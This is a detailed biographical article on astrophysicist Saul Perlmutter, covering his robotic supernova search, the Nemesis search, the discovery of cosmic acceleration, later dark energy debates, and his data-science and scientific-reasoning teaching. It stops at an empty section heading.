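# Saul Perlmutter: supernova cosmology, science advising and public reasoning

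## Education and the automated search for supernovae, 1977 to 1987

Saul Perlmutter (born 1959) is an American astrophysicist at the University of California, Berkeley, who shared the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. He has since taught scientific reasoning to people outside science and advised President Biden on science, including artificial intelligence. The work behind the prize began with a project he joined as a graduate student, which used a small robotic telescope near Berkeley to search for exploding stars.

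### From philosophy to physics

Perlmutter went to Quaker schools in Philadelphia. In his autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, he remembers them for encouraging critical thought and social concern. The mathematics and science teaching was excellent but went little beyond the fundamentals, and what excited him was learning to write.

Perlmutter entered Harvard in 1977 wanting to understand how the world works and how the mind works. He considered a double major in physics and philosophy, but it would have left no time for the humanities and social sciences. He chose physics because he thought he was more likely to return to philosophy later than to return to physics. He also became interested in cognitive science, a field close to his later teaching on how people fool themselves.

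After graduating in 1981, Perlmutter went to Berkeley, mainly because it had many strong experimental groups. He wanted a project with real data that bore on a deep philosophical question. He expected to end up at a particle accelerator but looked for something smaller first. In his second year he found the group of Richard Muller, a physicist at what is now Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The Physics History Network's *Saul Perlmutter* dates his research assistantship at the laboratory from 1983 to 1986.

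Muller had trained under Luis Alvarez, a Nobel laureate in particle physics who liked to work in other fields. In *The Acceleration of the Expansion of the Universe*, the particle physicist Gerson Goldhaber (2009) writes that the laboratory turned to astrophysics in the early 1970s, when Alvarez's group finished its work with bubble chambers, the liquid-filled tanks that record particle tracks. Muller wanted to measure the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and had to convince Alvarez that it was feasible before he got support. He and his colleagues then flew their detectors on U-2 aircraft.

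When Perlmutter joined, the group's weekly meeting covered a table-top cyclotron for dating samples, the bending of starlight by Jupiter, atmospheric carbon, and Alvarez and his son's theory that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. Perlmutter recalls that the group combined a can-do attitude to experiments with "rigorous skepticism of all claims". He chose its robotic supernova search because it might provide a measurement of the Hubble constant, a fundamental number that gives the present rate of the universe's expansion.

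### Standard candles and redshift

A supernova is an exploding star, bright enough at its peak to rival billions of Suns. Perlmutter (2011), in *Measuring the Acceleration of the Cosmic Expansion Using Supernovae*, his Nobel lecture, explains why cosmologists wanted to use them. Light thins out with the square of distance, so a lamp twice as far away looks a quarter as bright. If astronomers know the true brightness L of a source and measure its apparent brightness F, they can work out its distance:

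d = √(L / 4πF)

Astronomers call a source of known true brightness a standard candle. The fainter it appears, the farther away it is, and the longer ago its light set out, because light takes time to travel. Over very large distances, the expansion of the universe adds corrections to the relation between apparent brightness and distance.

Redshift measures how much the universe has expanded since the light left its source. As light travels, its wavelength stretches in the same proportion as the universe, which shifts it toward the red end of the spectrum. Astronomers write redshift as z, where 1 + z is the wavelength received divided by the wavelength emitted. Light that reaches us with z = 0.5 left its source when the distances between galaxies were two-thirds of what they are today.

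A supernova's brightness shows how long ago it exploded, and its redshift shows how much the universe has expanded since then. Plotting enough supernovae on one graph gives a history of the expansion. Astronomers expected the expansion to be slowing, because gravity pulls matter together. The amount of slowing would show whether the universe would expand forever or eventually collapse.

Walter Baade wrote about this measurement in 1938. It required a standard candle, but the supernovae that astronomers knew then differed in true brightness by more than a factor of two or three, and a factor of three in brightness causes an error of about 70 percent in distance. The idea stayed impractical for some fifty years.

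Type Ia supernovae are better candles than Type II supernovae because of how they explode. Jordin Kare, a fellow student in Muller's group, described the model popular at the time in a doctoral thesis (Kare (1984), in *An Automated Search for Supernovae*). A white dwarf, the dense remnant of a burnt-out star, draws hydrogen from a companion star. When it reaches a critical mass, about 1.4 times that of the Sun, it ignites and explodes, turning most of its material into radioactive nickel whose decay helps light the debris. Stars that explode at the same mass with the same fuel should be about equally bright. A Type II supernova occurs when a massive star's core collapses, and its brightness depends on the star's outer layers, which vary considerably from one star to the next.

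### The robotic search

Supernovae are rare. Kare assumed that each galaxy has one every 50 to 100 years, so finding them regularly means watching thousands of galaxies. Earlier astronomers photographed the same fields days or weeks apart and compared the plates by eye. A search with the 48-inch telescope at Palomar found 281 supernovae this way before it stopped in 1975, but the method was slow and often found supernovae well after their peak brightness.

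In the early 1970s the physicist Stirling Colgate proposed using a computer-controlled telescope to search for supernovae. He built one on a surplus radar mount, but it had not found a supernova by late 1984. In 1978 Muller suggested that Berkeley try again with newer technology. Perlmutter has credited Alvarez with passing the idea to Muller. This is broadly consistent with Kare's account, since Alvarez could have passed on someone else's idea.

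The newer technology was chiefly the charge-coupled device, or CCD, a light-sensitive chip later used in digital cameras. It is far more sensitive than film, and its output goes straight into a computer. The group's CCD was on loan from the manufacturer, RCA. The rest of the equipment was modest. From the spring of 1984 the group used a 30-inch telescope at the university's Leuschner Observatory, a few miles from the laboratory. A K-mart thermos jug held the liquid nitrogen that cooled the CCD, and a Betamax home video recorder stored the pictures for processing the next day.

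Kare describes the search cycle as it stood that November. The telescope pointed at a galaxy on the night's list and exposed the CCD for about 30 seconds. The software found five to ten bright foreground stars in the picture and used them to align it with a reference picture of the same galaxy to within a fraction of a pixel. It also used these stars to measure how much light the atmosphere was absorbing, so that it could match the brightness of the two pictures. Then it subtracted the reference from the new picture, which in principle left only new light.

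In practice the subtraction left plenty of false alarms, and most of the ingenuity went into removing them:

- Galaxy cores and foreground stars never cancelled perfectly. The group ran about ten test pictures of each galaxy, listed the pixels that came out bright more than once, and set the software to disregard those spots unless they became much brighter. The price was lower sensitivity in the cores of galaxies.
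- Cosmic rays, high-energy particles that leave a bright spot where they hit the chip, spoiled roughly one frame in ten. A second picture dealt with them, because the spot did not recur.
- Asteroids appeared in both pictures. They drift about ten pixels an hour, however, so a third picture an hour later exposed them. While the group worked from videotape, that third look usually came the next night.

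A point of light that appeared in all three pictures went to a human operator, who could ask for more observations and announce the find to other astronomers. Ordinary stars that suddenly flared could still be mistaken for supernovae. Kare accepted an occasional public false alarm in order to catch explosions early.

When Kare finished the thesis, the system had found no real supernova. To demonstrate it, Kare used a computer to add a fake supernova to a picture of the spiral galaxy NGC 628, and the subtraction recovered it. The fully automatic version of the software was not yet ready.

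By his own account, Perlmutter developed the software, and a little of the hardware, that automatically identified supernovae and ruled out asteroids and cosmic rays. Gerson Goldhaber also credits him with the analysis and software, but gives primary responsibility for the search to Carl Pennypacker, a more senior researcher, with help from the Berkeley astronomer Richard Treffers and others. Kare's thesis shows that the basic scheme of image subtraction and repeat observations was already in place by 1984, with much of the underlying code written by Roger Williams. In it, Kare thanks Perlmutter among the students who helped. Perlmutter most likely took a half-finished design and made it work unattended. *Automated search for supernova explosions* (Kare, Burns and colleagues, 1988), the group's journal paper, lists its nine authors alphabetically after Kare, so their order doesn't show how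 to divide the credit.

The search was running successfully by 1986, when Perlmutter received his doctorate and stayed on to collect its results. Kare had projected about two supernovae a week from some 6,000 galaxies. But the search found only 20 in five years, from 1,800 galaxies observed at about one a minute, according to Judith Goldhaber's 1992 article for the laboratory, *LBL study of supernovas has surprising results*. (Gerson Goldhaber's history gives about 25; Perlmutter's Nobel lecture also gives 20.) From these, the team concluded that galaxies like the Milky Way produce a supernova at least once every 30 years, compared with earlier estimates of one every 100 to 300 years. Muller explained the difference by saying that many supernovae are too dim and brief for less systematic searches to catch.

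### The search for Nemesis

Perlmutter's thesis used the same telescope for a different purpose. In November 1983 Muller's group received a paper by David Raup and Jack Sepkoski, paleontologists at the University of Chicago, who had found that mass extinctions in the oceans recurred every 26 million years. Muller (1985), in *Evidence for a Solar Companion Star*, writes that he doubted this until he had repeated many of the calculations himself. Raup and Sepkoski put the odds of such a regular pattern arising by chance at about one in a thousand.

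To explain an apparent 26-million-year cycle of mass extinctions, Muller, Marc Davis and Piet Hut proposed that a faint star orbits the Sun, and suggested the name Nemesis. On each close approach, its gravity would disturb the cloud of comets at the edge of the solar system and send about a billion of them inward, of which perhaps two dozen would hit the Earth. The astronomers Whitmire and Jackson independently proposed essentially the same theory. By Kepler's law, a star with a 26-million-year orbit would have an average distance from the Sun 88,000 times the Earth's, and its orbit would have a long axis of 2.8 light-years. The last extinction was about 13 million years ago, so the star should now be near the farthest point of its orbit.

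Such a star could have gone unnoticed. Muller thought it was probably a red dwarf, the most common kind of star and a dim one. Astronomers usually identify nearby stars by their brightness or their fast motion across the sky, and Nemesis would have neither. It could already be in a catalogue, among the many stars whose distance nobody had measured.

Perlmutter searched for Nemesis by looking for parallax, the small shift in a nearby star's apparent position as the Earth moves around the Sun. For a star as close as Nemesis, the shift over six months would be at least 2.5 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Measuring it meant taking two pictures of the same field months apart and lining them up by their background stars, much as the supernova software already did. In his thesis, *An astrometric search for a stellar companion to the sun* (1986), Perlmutter drew up a list of 2,770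 faint red stars from the Dearborn Observatory catalogue. With ten or more background stars in the picture, he could measure a shift to about 0.2 arcseconds, precise enough to recognize Nemesis from pictures only two months apart.

Perlmutter reported results for 41 stars, about 1.5 percent of the list, and none was nearby. Red dwarfs made up only about three-quarters of the kinds of star that Nemesis could have been, so the thesis showed that the method worked but barely tested the hypothesis. In the 1985 paper, Muller had expected to finish photographing 5,000 red stars by the end of 1984 and saw a good chance of identifying the companion soon.

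The group continued the search after Perlmutter's thesis. At the time of *In search of Nemesis*, a later progress report, it was working through 3,098 fields and eliminating stars every clear night. The star has never been found. *Nemesis Star Theory*, a Space.com overview, notes that recent surveys found no evidence of such a star, though a 2017 study suggested that the Sun may have had a companion in the very distant past. In *Seeking a Companion*, the astrophysicist Brian Koberlein describes an infrared survey from space that ruled out anything larger than Jupiter within 82,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Muller's star would now be about twice that far away, but it would have at least fifty times Jupiter's mass and be far brighter, so the survey is strong evidence against it.

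### A better candle

In 1980 Muller's group planned to measure the Hubble constant with Type II supernovae, working out each explosion's true brightness from the speed and temperature of its expanding surface. By the time the robot was running, Type Ia supernovae were an alternative. Astronomers had long put every supernova without hydrogen in its spectrum into a single class, Type I, which turned out to include both exploding white dwarfs and some collapsing massive stars. In 1985 Panagia, Uomoto and Kirshner, and Wheeler and Levreault published papers that separated out the subclass now known as Type Ia.

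Perlmutter singles out a chart by Panagia showing that supernovae varied greatly in brightness in spiral galaxies but were closely clustered in elliptical ones. Elliptical galaxies consist mostly of old stars, and Type II supernovae do not occur in them. Spiral galaxies also contain dust, which dims some supernovae more than others. The chart therefore suggested that a uniform kind of supernova had been hidden among the rest. Gustav Tammann and his student Bruno Leibundgut argued especially strongly that Type Ia supernovae were uniform.

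The evidence came from nearby explosions, and nobody yet knew whether white dwarfs had exploded in the same way billions of years earlier. But Type Ia supernovae were much brighter than the average Type II, so astronomers could hope to see them at far greater distances. Perlmutter and Pennypacker already had experience with CCDs and software that could find a new point of light among many images. Late in 1987 they proposed to return to Baade's idea and look for Type Ia supernovae several billion light-years away.

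## The Supernova Cosmology Project and the accelerating universe, 1987 to 2026

In late 1987 Perlmutter and Pennypacker proposed to measure how fast gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe. The robotic search had photographed one nearby galaxy at a time. The new project would use a wide-field CCD camera on a 4-meter telescope to photograph thousands of distant galaxies at once and tens of thousands in a night. Perlmutter recalls in *Biographical*, his Nobel autobiography, that they hoped to find enough supernovae at redshifts up to about 0.3 within several years. Muller was skeptical but supported them, and in 1988 the search became one of the founding projects of Berkeley's Center for Particle Astrophysics. It later became known as the Supernova Cosmology Project (SCP).

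The project began badly. The group built a lens and camera for the Anglo-Australian Telescope, but had good weather on only two and a half of more than a dozen nights over almost two years. The camera worked well, and other astronomers used it for years, but by the end of 1991 the group had not confirmed any supernovae. The only precedent was a two-year search by a Danish team, which found just one distant Type Ia supernova, at z = 0.31, 18 days after its peak.

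The group had its first success in 1992, using a smaller telescope on La Palma, in the Canary Islands. It found a Type Ia supernova at z = 0.458 (Perlmutter gives 0.45), the most distant then known. The discovery brought the world's sample of distant Type Ia supernovae to two. By then Muller had moved on to studying the ice ages, and Pennypacker was spending most of his time on an astronomy program for high schools. Perlmutter took over as leader that year, with strong support from Gerson Goldhaber, who had joined in 1989.

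### Supernovae on demand

To use a distant supernova, the group needed a spectrum to confirm its type and redshift, then repeated brightness measurements over the following weeks. Both required time on very large telescopes. Telescope committees would not reserve time for a supernova that might never appear, and without telescope time the group could not prove that it was finding distant supernovae.

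Perlmutter solved this by finding supernovae in batches on a chosen date. The group photographed its fields just after a new moon and again just before the next one. According to Goldhaber, the new images went to Berkeley the same night, software subtracted the old images the next morning, and people checked the candidates within a few hours. Among many thousands of galaxies, a few new supernovae were almost certain, even though any one galaxy was unlikely to contain one. Because only about three weeks separated the two sets of images, most of these supernovae were still brightening. The group could therefore book the large telescopes in advance.

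Riess, Filippenko and colleagues (1998) point out in *Observational Evidence from Supernovae for an Accelerating Universe and a Cosmological Constant* that the Danish team had already spaced its observations across the lunar month and subtracted images. The SCP searched enough galaxies to make the method dependable. It found six distant supernovae in 1993, nine in 1995, seven in 1996 and 19 in 1997.

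Distant supernovae were also hard to compare with nearby ones because their light is redshifted. Blue light that leaves a supernova at z = 0.5 with a wavelength of 440 nanometers reaches us as red light at 660 nanometers, so a blue filter captures a different part of the spectrum than it does for a nearby supernova. Earlier astronomers had used the same filter for both and calculated a large correction. Alex Kim, Ariel Goobar and Perlmutter instead used a red filter for the distant supernovae and a blue one for the nearby ones, which left only a small correction to calculate.

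Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a larger number means a fainter object and a difference of 0.1 means a change in brightness of about 10 percent. For redshifts below 0.6, the new filter correction varied by less than 0.04 magnitudes between Type Ia spectra.

### Correcting the candle

Type Ia supernovae were also less uniform than astronomers had hoped. In 1993 Mark Phillips reported that their peak brightness varied by a factor of three, but that the brighter ones faded more slowly. Astronomers could therefore correct a supernova's brightness by measuring how much it dimmed in the 15 days after its peak. The Calán/Tololo survey in Chile supplied the nearby supernovae needed to calibrate the method. For 18 supernovae that the survey caught early, the correction reduced the scatter in brightness from 0.26 to 0.17 magnitudes.

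Perlmutter expressed the same relation as a "stretch factor", s, the amount by which one must stretch a standard curve of brightness against time to fit a particular supernova. The SCP later used this correction:

corrected magnitude = measured magnitude + α(s − 1)

The best-fitting α was about 0.6. A supernova that brightens and fades 10 percent more slowly than the standard has s = 1.1, so the correction makes it 0.06 magnitudes fainter to match the standard.

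### From seven supernovae to 42

The brightness of distant supernovae depends on what the universe contains. Ω_M is the density of matter as a fraction of the density that would by itself make space flat. The cosmological constant, Λ, is a constant energy of empty space that speeds up the expansion. Its density in the same units is Ω_Λ, and in a flat universe Ω_M + Ω_Λ = 1.

The SCP's first result suggested a universe dense in matter. In *Measurements of the Cosmological Parameters Omega and Lambda*, Perlmutter, Gabi and colleagues (1997) analyzed seven supernovae at redshifts from 0.35 to 0.46, five of which they could correct for how fast they faded. For a flat universe, they found Ω_M = 0.94 (+0.34/−0.28), which implied a cosmological constant near zero, and they put Ω_Λ below 0.51 with 95 percent confidence.

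The Hubble Space Telescope precisely measured another supernova, at z = 0.83. Adding it to the five lowered the estimate of Ω_M considerably, to 0.6 ± 0.2. The team submitted this result to *Nature* in October 1997.

By then Goldhaber had a stronger result from a larger sample. In September he took 38 supernovae and worked out by hand the matter density each implied. For a flat universe, the values peaked between 0.2 and 0.3. With no cosmological constant, 25 of the 38 implied a negative matter density, which is physically impossible. Some members of the team were unconvinced, and the group spent the next three months remeasuring the supernovae and calculating the errors.

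Perlmutter presented 40 supernovae at the American Astronomical Society meeting in Washington on January 8, 1998. The final paper, *Measurements of Omega and Lambda from 42 High-Redshift Supernovae* (Perlmutter, Aldering and colleagues, 1999), compared 42 supernovae at redshifts from 0.18 to 0.83 with 18 nearby ones. Assuming a flat universe, the team found Ω_M = 0.28, with a statistical error of +0.09 or −0.08 and a systematic error of +0.05 or −0.04. Without that assumption, they were 99 percent confident that the cosmological constant was positive, even after allowing for the systematic errors they had identified.

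The supernovae measured one combination of the two densities much better than either density alone:

0.8 Ω_M − 0.6 Ω_Λ ≈ −0.2 ± 0.1

The flat universe with Ω_M = 0.28 and Ω_Λ = 0.72 fits this relation. An empty universe would give 0, and a flat universe of matter alone would give 0.8.

The new Ω_Λ of 0.72 was well above the limit of 0.51 the team had published in 1997. Most of the change came from one supernova, SN 1994H, which was unusually bright and had no spectrum to confirm that it was a Type Ia. Nobody could tell that it was an outlier among five supernovae, but it stood out clearly among 42. Perlmutter and colleagues found that the 1997 result would have agreed with the new one to within the errors if SN 1994H had been left out. Better filter corrections made little difference.

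### A worked example at z = 0.5

For a flat universe, the distance that determines a supernova's apparent brightness is:

d = (1 + z)(c/H₀) ∫₀ᶻ dx / √(Ω_M(1 + x)³ + Ω_Λ)

Here c is the speed of light and H₀ is the Hubble constant. An empty universe is not flat, and its formula is simply d = (c/H₀)(z + z²/2). At z = 0.5, the formulas give these distances:

| Universe | Ω_M | Ω_Λ | Distance, in units of c/H₀ |
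|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flat, matter alone | 1 | 0 | 0.551 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Flat, with a cosmological constant | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.666 |

The difference in magnitudes between two distances is 5 log₁₀(d₁/d₂). In the universe with a cosmological constant, the supernova looks 0.41 magnitudes fainter (about a third less light) than in the flat universe of matter alone, and 0.14 magnitudes fainter (about 12 percent less light) than in the empty universe. The real supernovae showed the same pattern. As a group, they were over 0.4 magnitudes too faint for the matter-only universe and almost 0.15 magnitudes too faint for the empty one.

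The first gap rules out only a flat universe made entirely of matter. Supernovae would also look faint in a universe with very little matter, because its expansion would hardly slow down. The second gap is the evidence for acceleration.

In an empty universe, nothing slows the expansion or speeds it up. Matter slows the expansion, so in a universe with matter it would have been faster in the past. The universe would then have needed less time to grow by a given factor, so light from a supernova at z = 0.5 would have traveled for less time and the supernova would look brighter than in an empty universe. Unless something speeds up the expansion, supernovae should look no fainter than they would in an empty universe. The observed supernovae did look fainter, so the expansion must have been slower in the past and sped up since.

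Perlmutter and colleagues calculated that, in their best-fitting flat universe, the expansion stopped slowing and began to accelerate at a redshift of about 0.73, over six billion years ago. Before then, matter was dense enough for its gravity to dominate. As space expanded, matter thinned out while the cosmological constant stayed the same.

### The High-Z team and the Nobel Prize

Brian Schmidt had organized a competing group, the High-Z Supernova Search Team, by the time the SCP's batch method was working. Riess and colleagues used 16 distant supernovae and 34 nearby ones. The distant ones were 10 to 15 percent farther away than they should have been in a low-density universe without a cosmological constant. Two methods of analysis favored acceleration at 2.8σ and 3.9σ. (One σ is a standard deviation, and chance produces a 3σ departure about once in 370 tries.)

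The High-Z team used each supernova's color to estimate how much dust had dimmed it. The SCP instead removed the supernovae that dust had probably reddened and checked that the rest had the same average color as the nearby ones. It argued that the High-Z method could overcorrect distant supernovae, whose colors were harder to measure, but got nearly the same answer when it tried that method.

The agreement was strong evidence, although the two results weren't fully independent. Both teams relied heavily on the same nearby supernovae observed from Chile, and two of the High-Z team's 16 distant supernovae came from the SCP. Alexei Filippenko, who had moved from the SCP to the High-Z team, was an author of both main papers.

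The SCP was first to show its evidence in public, and the High-Z team was first to submit a full paper claiming acceleration, so which team was first depends on what counts as the discovery. In support of the SCP's claim, Goldhaber cites Perlmutter's talks in San Diego, Berkeley and Santa Cruz between October and December 1997, and the January meeting. Goldhaber was not a neutral source, but a video of the Berkeley talk supports his account. Both teams presented their evidence at a conference in California on February 18, 1998, where Filippenko said that the High-Z team had established the acceleration. The High-Z team submitted its main paper on March 13, almost six months before the SCP submitted its own.

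Perlmutter, Riess and Schmidt shared the 2006 Shaw Prize, and both full teams shared the 2007 Gruber Cosmology Prize and the 2015 Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics. Perlmutter received half of the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Schmidt and Riess received a quarter each.

### Dust and evolving supernovae

The case for acceleration depended on distant supernovae looking about 15 percent too faint, which dust could also cause. Ordinary dust absorbs more blue light than red, so it should have made the distant supernovae redder. Perlmutter and colleagues found almost the same average reddening in the nearby supernovae (0.033 magnitudes) as in the distant ones (0.035). Removing the reddest quarter of the distant supernovae, along with two unusually faint ones, changed the estimate of Ω_M by only 0.03.

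"Grey" dust, with larger grains, was harder to exclude because it would dim all colors about equally. But it would probably be patchy, which would make the distant supernovae vary more in brightness than the nearby ones, and they did not. Only grey dust that was spread very smoothly could have gone undetected.

Supernovae might also have been different billions of years ago, when the stars that produced them were younger. The distant explosions had similar spectra to the nearby ones and took about the same time to brighten. But that evidence could not rule out a change in true brightness of up to about 0.1 magnitudes, close to the 0.15 that needed explaining. The team judged an explanation without a cosmological constant "unlikely but not impossible".

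A much more distant supernova provided a better test. Grey dust, or a steady change in supernovae, should make them look increasingly faint with distance, relative to their expected brightness in a coasting universe. If the universe was slowing down before it began to accelerate, that trend should reverse at high redshift. In 2001 Riess and Nugent, in *The Farthest Known Supernova*, reported an apparent Type Ia at about z = 1.7. Although it was only one supernova, it was as bright as expected from an early period of slowing, and too bright for grey dust or a steady change in supernovae.

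Evidence from outside supernova research agreed with the supernova result. Measurements of the cosmic microwave background showed that space is close to flat, but studies of galaxy clusters found only about 30 percent of the matter needed to make it so, which meant that something other than matter had to supply the rest.

### Is dark energy changing?

Physicists still don't know what dark energy is. If it is the energy of empty space, the value expected from particle physics is too large by a factor of about 10¹²², as Perlmutter told the Berkeley audience in 1997. Most later work has therefore focused on whether dark energy behaves like a cosmological constant.

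Cosmologists describe its behavior with w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1 at all times. If w is above −1, dark energy thins out as the universe expands. To test for change, researchers commonly fit:

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here a is the size of the universe relative to today, w₀ is the present value, and wₐ describes how w has changed.

The SCP's Union3 compilation puts 2,087 supernovae from 24 datasets on one distance scale. In *Union Through UNITY* (2023), the team fitted the cosmology together with the brightness corrections and the effects of missing fainter supernovae. They found a weak disagreement with a cosmological constant, between 1.7σ and 2.6σ, favoring w₀ above −1 and negative wₐ. That would mean dark energy is now weakening. A January 2026 update, *Union3.1*, remeasured the supernovae's host galaxies, because a supernova's corrected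 brightness varies slightly with the mass of its galaxy.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, measures the expansion differently. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, and astronomers use that distance as a standard ruler. In March 2025 the DESI team combined a map of nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars with other measurements and found stronger signs that dark energy is weakening. According to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026), the evidence depends on combining datasets, and a 2026 result moved part of it back toward constant dark energy.

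*Supernovae Unite* (2026) describes SN-Unite, the largest supernova sample, which merges two earlier collections and contains 2,884 likely Type Ia supernovae. According to Space Daily's *For nearly three decades, standard cosmology has treated dark energy* (2026), the sample strengthens the hint that dark energy changes over time when researchers combine it with other measurements, but they do not detect a change from supernovae alone.

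Some cosmologists are already persuaded that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" of this. The supernova evidence alone is too weak to support that much confidence. Weakening dark energy would not contradict the 1998 discovery, since the expansion could have sped up for billions of years even if the acceleration is now fading.

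### The age of the exploding stars

Young-Wook Lee's group at Yonsei University in Seoul has challenged the claim that the universe's expansion is accelerating. *Evidence for strong progenitor age dependence of type Ia supernova luminosity standardization* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reported that supernovae from younger stars remain fainter after the usual corrections, at a significance of 4.6σ. Distant supernovae exploded when the universe was younger, so on average their parent stars were younger too. If astronomers ignore this, they will mistake some of the faintness for extra distance and overestimate the acceleration. In *Strong Progenitor Age-bias in Supernova Cosmology. II* (2025), the group argued that correcting for age brings the supernova data into line with DESI's galaxy measurements and suggests that the expansion is not accelerating now.

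This revives the worry about evolving supernovae that the SCP had raised in 1999, with more data behind it. A weak point is that astronomers can't observe the age of the star that exploded, so they estimate the average age of the stars in its galaxy, which may be quite different. Critics also argued in 2026 that the proposed effects were negligible or that existing corrections already accounted for them. *Still non-accelerating* (2026) defended the age correction, replying that the result holds however one converts a galaxy's age into the age of the parent star. *Cosmic crisis averted as supernovae put dark energy back on track*, published in Physics World in June 2026, reported a new study confirming the acceleration.

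An age effect of some size is plausible, and it could change estimates of how dark energy behaves. But it would have to be large, grow with redshift in the right way and remain after the corrections astronomers already make for each galaxy's mass to overturn the conclusion that the expansion is accelerating. The critics dispute that it meets any of these conditions, and acceleration remains the better-supported conclusion.

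### The Roman Space Telescope

Since 1999 Perlmutter has worked on plans for a space telescope to measure the history of the universe's expansion more precisely. The first was a Berkeley proposal called SNAP, the SuperNova/Acceleration Probe. It led to plans for a Joint Dark Energy Mission. In 2008 Goldhaber hoped that this mission would show within ten years whether dark energy is constant. NASA later took up the same goal in a broader mission, the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope.

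Roman launched on August 30, 2026, and began a three-month journey to its observing position, according to collectSPACE's *NASA launches Roman Space Telescope to provide wide view of cosmos* (2026). NASA expects it to discover thousands of supernovae. Individual surveys have usually covered only about a factor of two in redshift, so compilations such as Union3 must combine many of them. A small calibration error between telescopes can then look like a change in dark energy. Roman can observe supernovae over a wide range of redshifts with one instrument, which should make such errors easier to find.

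## Data science and the teaching of scientific reasoning, 2004 to 2026

Perlmutter joined Berkeley's physics faculty in 2004, after nearly two decades as a researcher at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory. The university asked him to teach a course called "Physics and Music". Perlmutter plays the violin, but he says in a 2024 interview with Molly Galvin, *This Is Also a Time of Great Possibility and Great Capability*, that he expected the course to combine the dullest parts of both subjects. While planning it, he found that music could introduce some basic ideas in physics. He used those ideas in the last lecture to explain modern cosmology, and he thought students understood it better that way. Music and cosmology share a good deal of physics, since a musical note and the light of a star can both be split into frequencies, and the early universe was full of sound waves.

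### The Berkeley Institute for Data Science

By the early 2010s, researchers in many fields had more data than they had the skills or software to use. Berkeley launched the Berkeley Institute for Data Science (BIDS) in December 2013 to address this problem, with Perlmutter as its first director. The Moore and Sloan foundations had pledged $37.8 million over five years. According to eCampus News, Berkeley shared this money with New York University and the University of Washington. At the launch, Perlmutter said that data science could help scholars find existing work and add to it, and suggested inventing an equivalent of the peer-reviewed journal.

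BIDS brought together researchers from different departments and supported people who wrote scientific software, work that universities had rarely rewarded. It hosted developers of NumPy, a free library that scientists in many fields use for calculations in the programming language Python.

Perlmutter had pushed strongly for astronomers to share their software, but he told Galvin that their success had created a new problem. When several groups write their own programs, a disagreement between their results can expose a bug, which is much harder to find once everyone uses the same program. He stepped down as faculty director in December 2023, so later biographies that give him that title are out of date.

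### A course from the lunch table

Perlmutter's best-known course grew out of conversations at the laboratory. He noticed that scientists at lunch discussed politics quite differently from the people he read about in the newspapers. In the Inner Cosmos podcast interview *How can we improve political dialog?* (2026), he also recalls watching a political debate, probably about the US debt ceiling, and missing the way scientists talk through a problem. He could not think of any physics, chemistry or biology course that taught this, and young researchers picked it up from older ones.

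Perlmutter developed the course "Sense and Sensibility and Science" with the philosopher John Campbell and the social psychologist Robert MacCoun after Berkeley invited proposals for "Big Ideas" courses that crossed disciplines. They put up a sign that read, "Are you embarrassed watching our society make decisions?" and invited people to help invent the course. About thirty people came each Friday afternoon, and the group settled on 23 concepts to start with.

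Sources differ on when teaching began. The San Francisco Chronicle gives 2013, in an article excerpted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Balanced Approach* (2026), while Times Higher Education says Perlmutter has run the class since 2018. The earlier date is much more likely, because *Teaching Scientific Reasoning and Data Science* (Yin, 2022), a conference abstract, already described ten years of work on the course.

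By 2024 the course had 300 students, who took lectures on Zoom and met in smaller groups in person, according to Berkeley News. The political scientist Amy Lerman was then teaching it with Perlmutter. In 2022 he taught it with Alison Gopnik and Johann Frick, and student journalists interviewed all three for *A Novel Approach to Science and Society* (Kiran, Qian and Krishnapura, 2022). Harvard, the University of California, Irvine, and the University of Chicago have adopted versions of the course.

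Much of the teaching is practical. *A new Big Problems course offers scientific thinking to improve decision-making* (Steimer, 2024) describes the Chicago class on instruments, where students use slow-motion cameras and split light into its colors to show how much the unaided senses miss. Berkeley students have to attempt a difficult conversation with a friend or relative. Perlmutter also asks them for the second-longest time they have spent on a problem, to leave out the one time they became obsessed. Some say hours and others a few days. He tells them that good problems can take years, and that scientists need enough confidence to keep going that long.

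Perlmutter, Campbell and MacCoun turned the course into a book, *Third Millennium Thinking*, which Berkeley Lab (2024) announced in March of that year. Perlmutter also developed a high school version, *Scientific Thinking for All: A Toolkit*, with Berkeley's Lawrence Hall of Science and Nobel Prize Outreach. At UNSW's Sydney event *Facts, Fictions and Critical Thinking*, he said that schools around the world were testing it and that he had talked to the OECD and UNESCO about wider use. He hopes such teaching will be standard within 15 or 20 years. Wonderfest, a science education group, gave Perlmutter its 2026 Sagan Prize and highlighted the course and his public work on critical thinking in its notice.

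### Confidence as a probability

One of the first ideas in the course is that people should say how sure they are. Perlmutter is sure enough that an airplane will fly to bet his life on it when he boards one, but he holds other beliefs with perhaps 70 percent confidence. Someone who is 90 percent confident should expect to be wrong one time in ten, so changing their mind is less embarrassing.

Stated probabilities can also be checked. Suppose someone makes 50 predictions with 90 percent confidence. About five should turn out wrong. If 15 do, the person should have said 70 percent. Forecasters often measure this with the Brier score, the average of

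(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For someone who is right 70 percent of the time, saying 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.21. Saying 90 percent gives 0.25 and claiming certainty gives 0.30, so exaggeration costs points.

In Sydney, Perlmutter imagined one candidate who guarantees that a new health care system will work and another who is 78 percent confident that it will and promises to fix whatever goes wrong. He wants voters to choose the second, because he thinks the first must be making it up. But the second could be making up the figure too, and one system's success or failure wouldn't show whether 78 percent was right. The promise to monitor and repair the system is more useful to voters than the number.

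Perlmutter thinks health officials made a similar mistake in the pandemic by sounding more certain than they were. He would have compared the pandemic to a football game against the virus, in which the public expects the coach to call new plays. He accepts that some people might have been less willing to follow advice that came with doubts, and says he would probably have done worse than the officials.

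### Signal and noise

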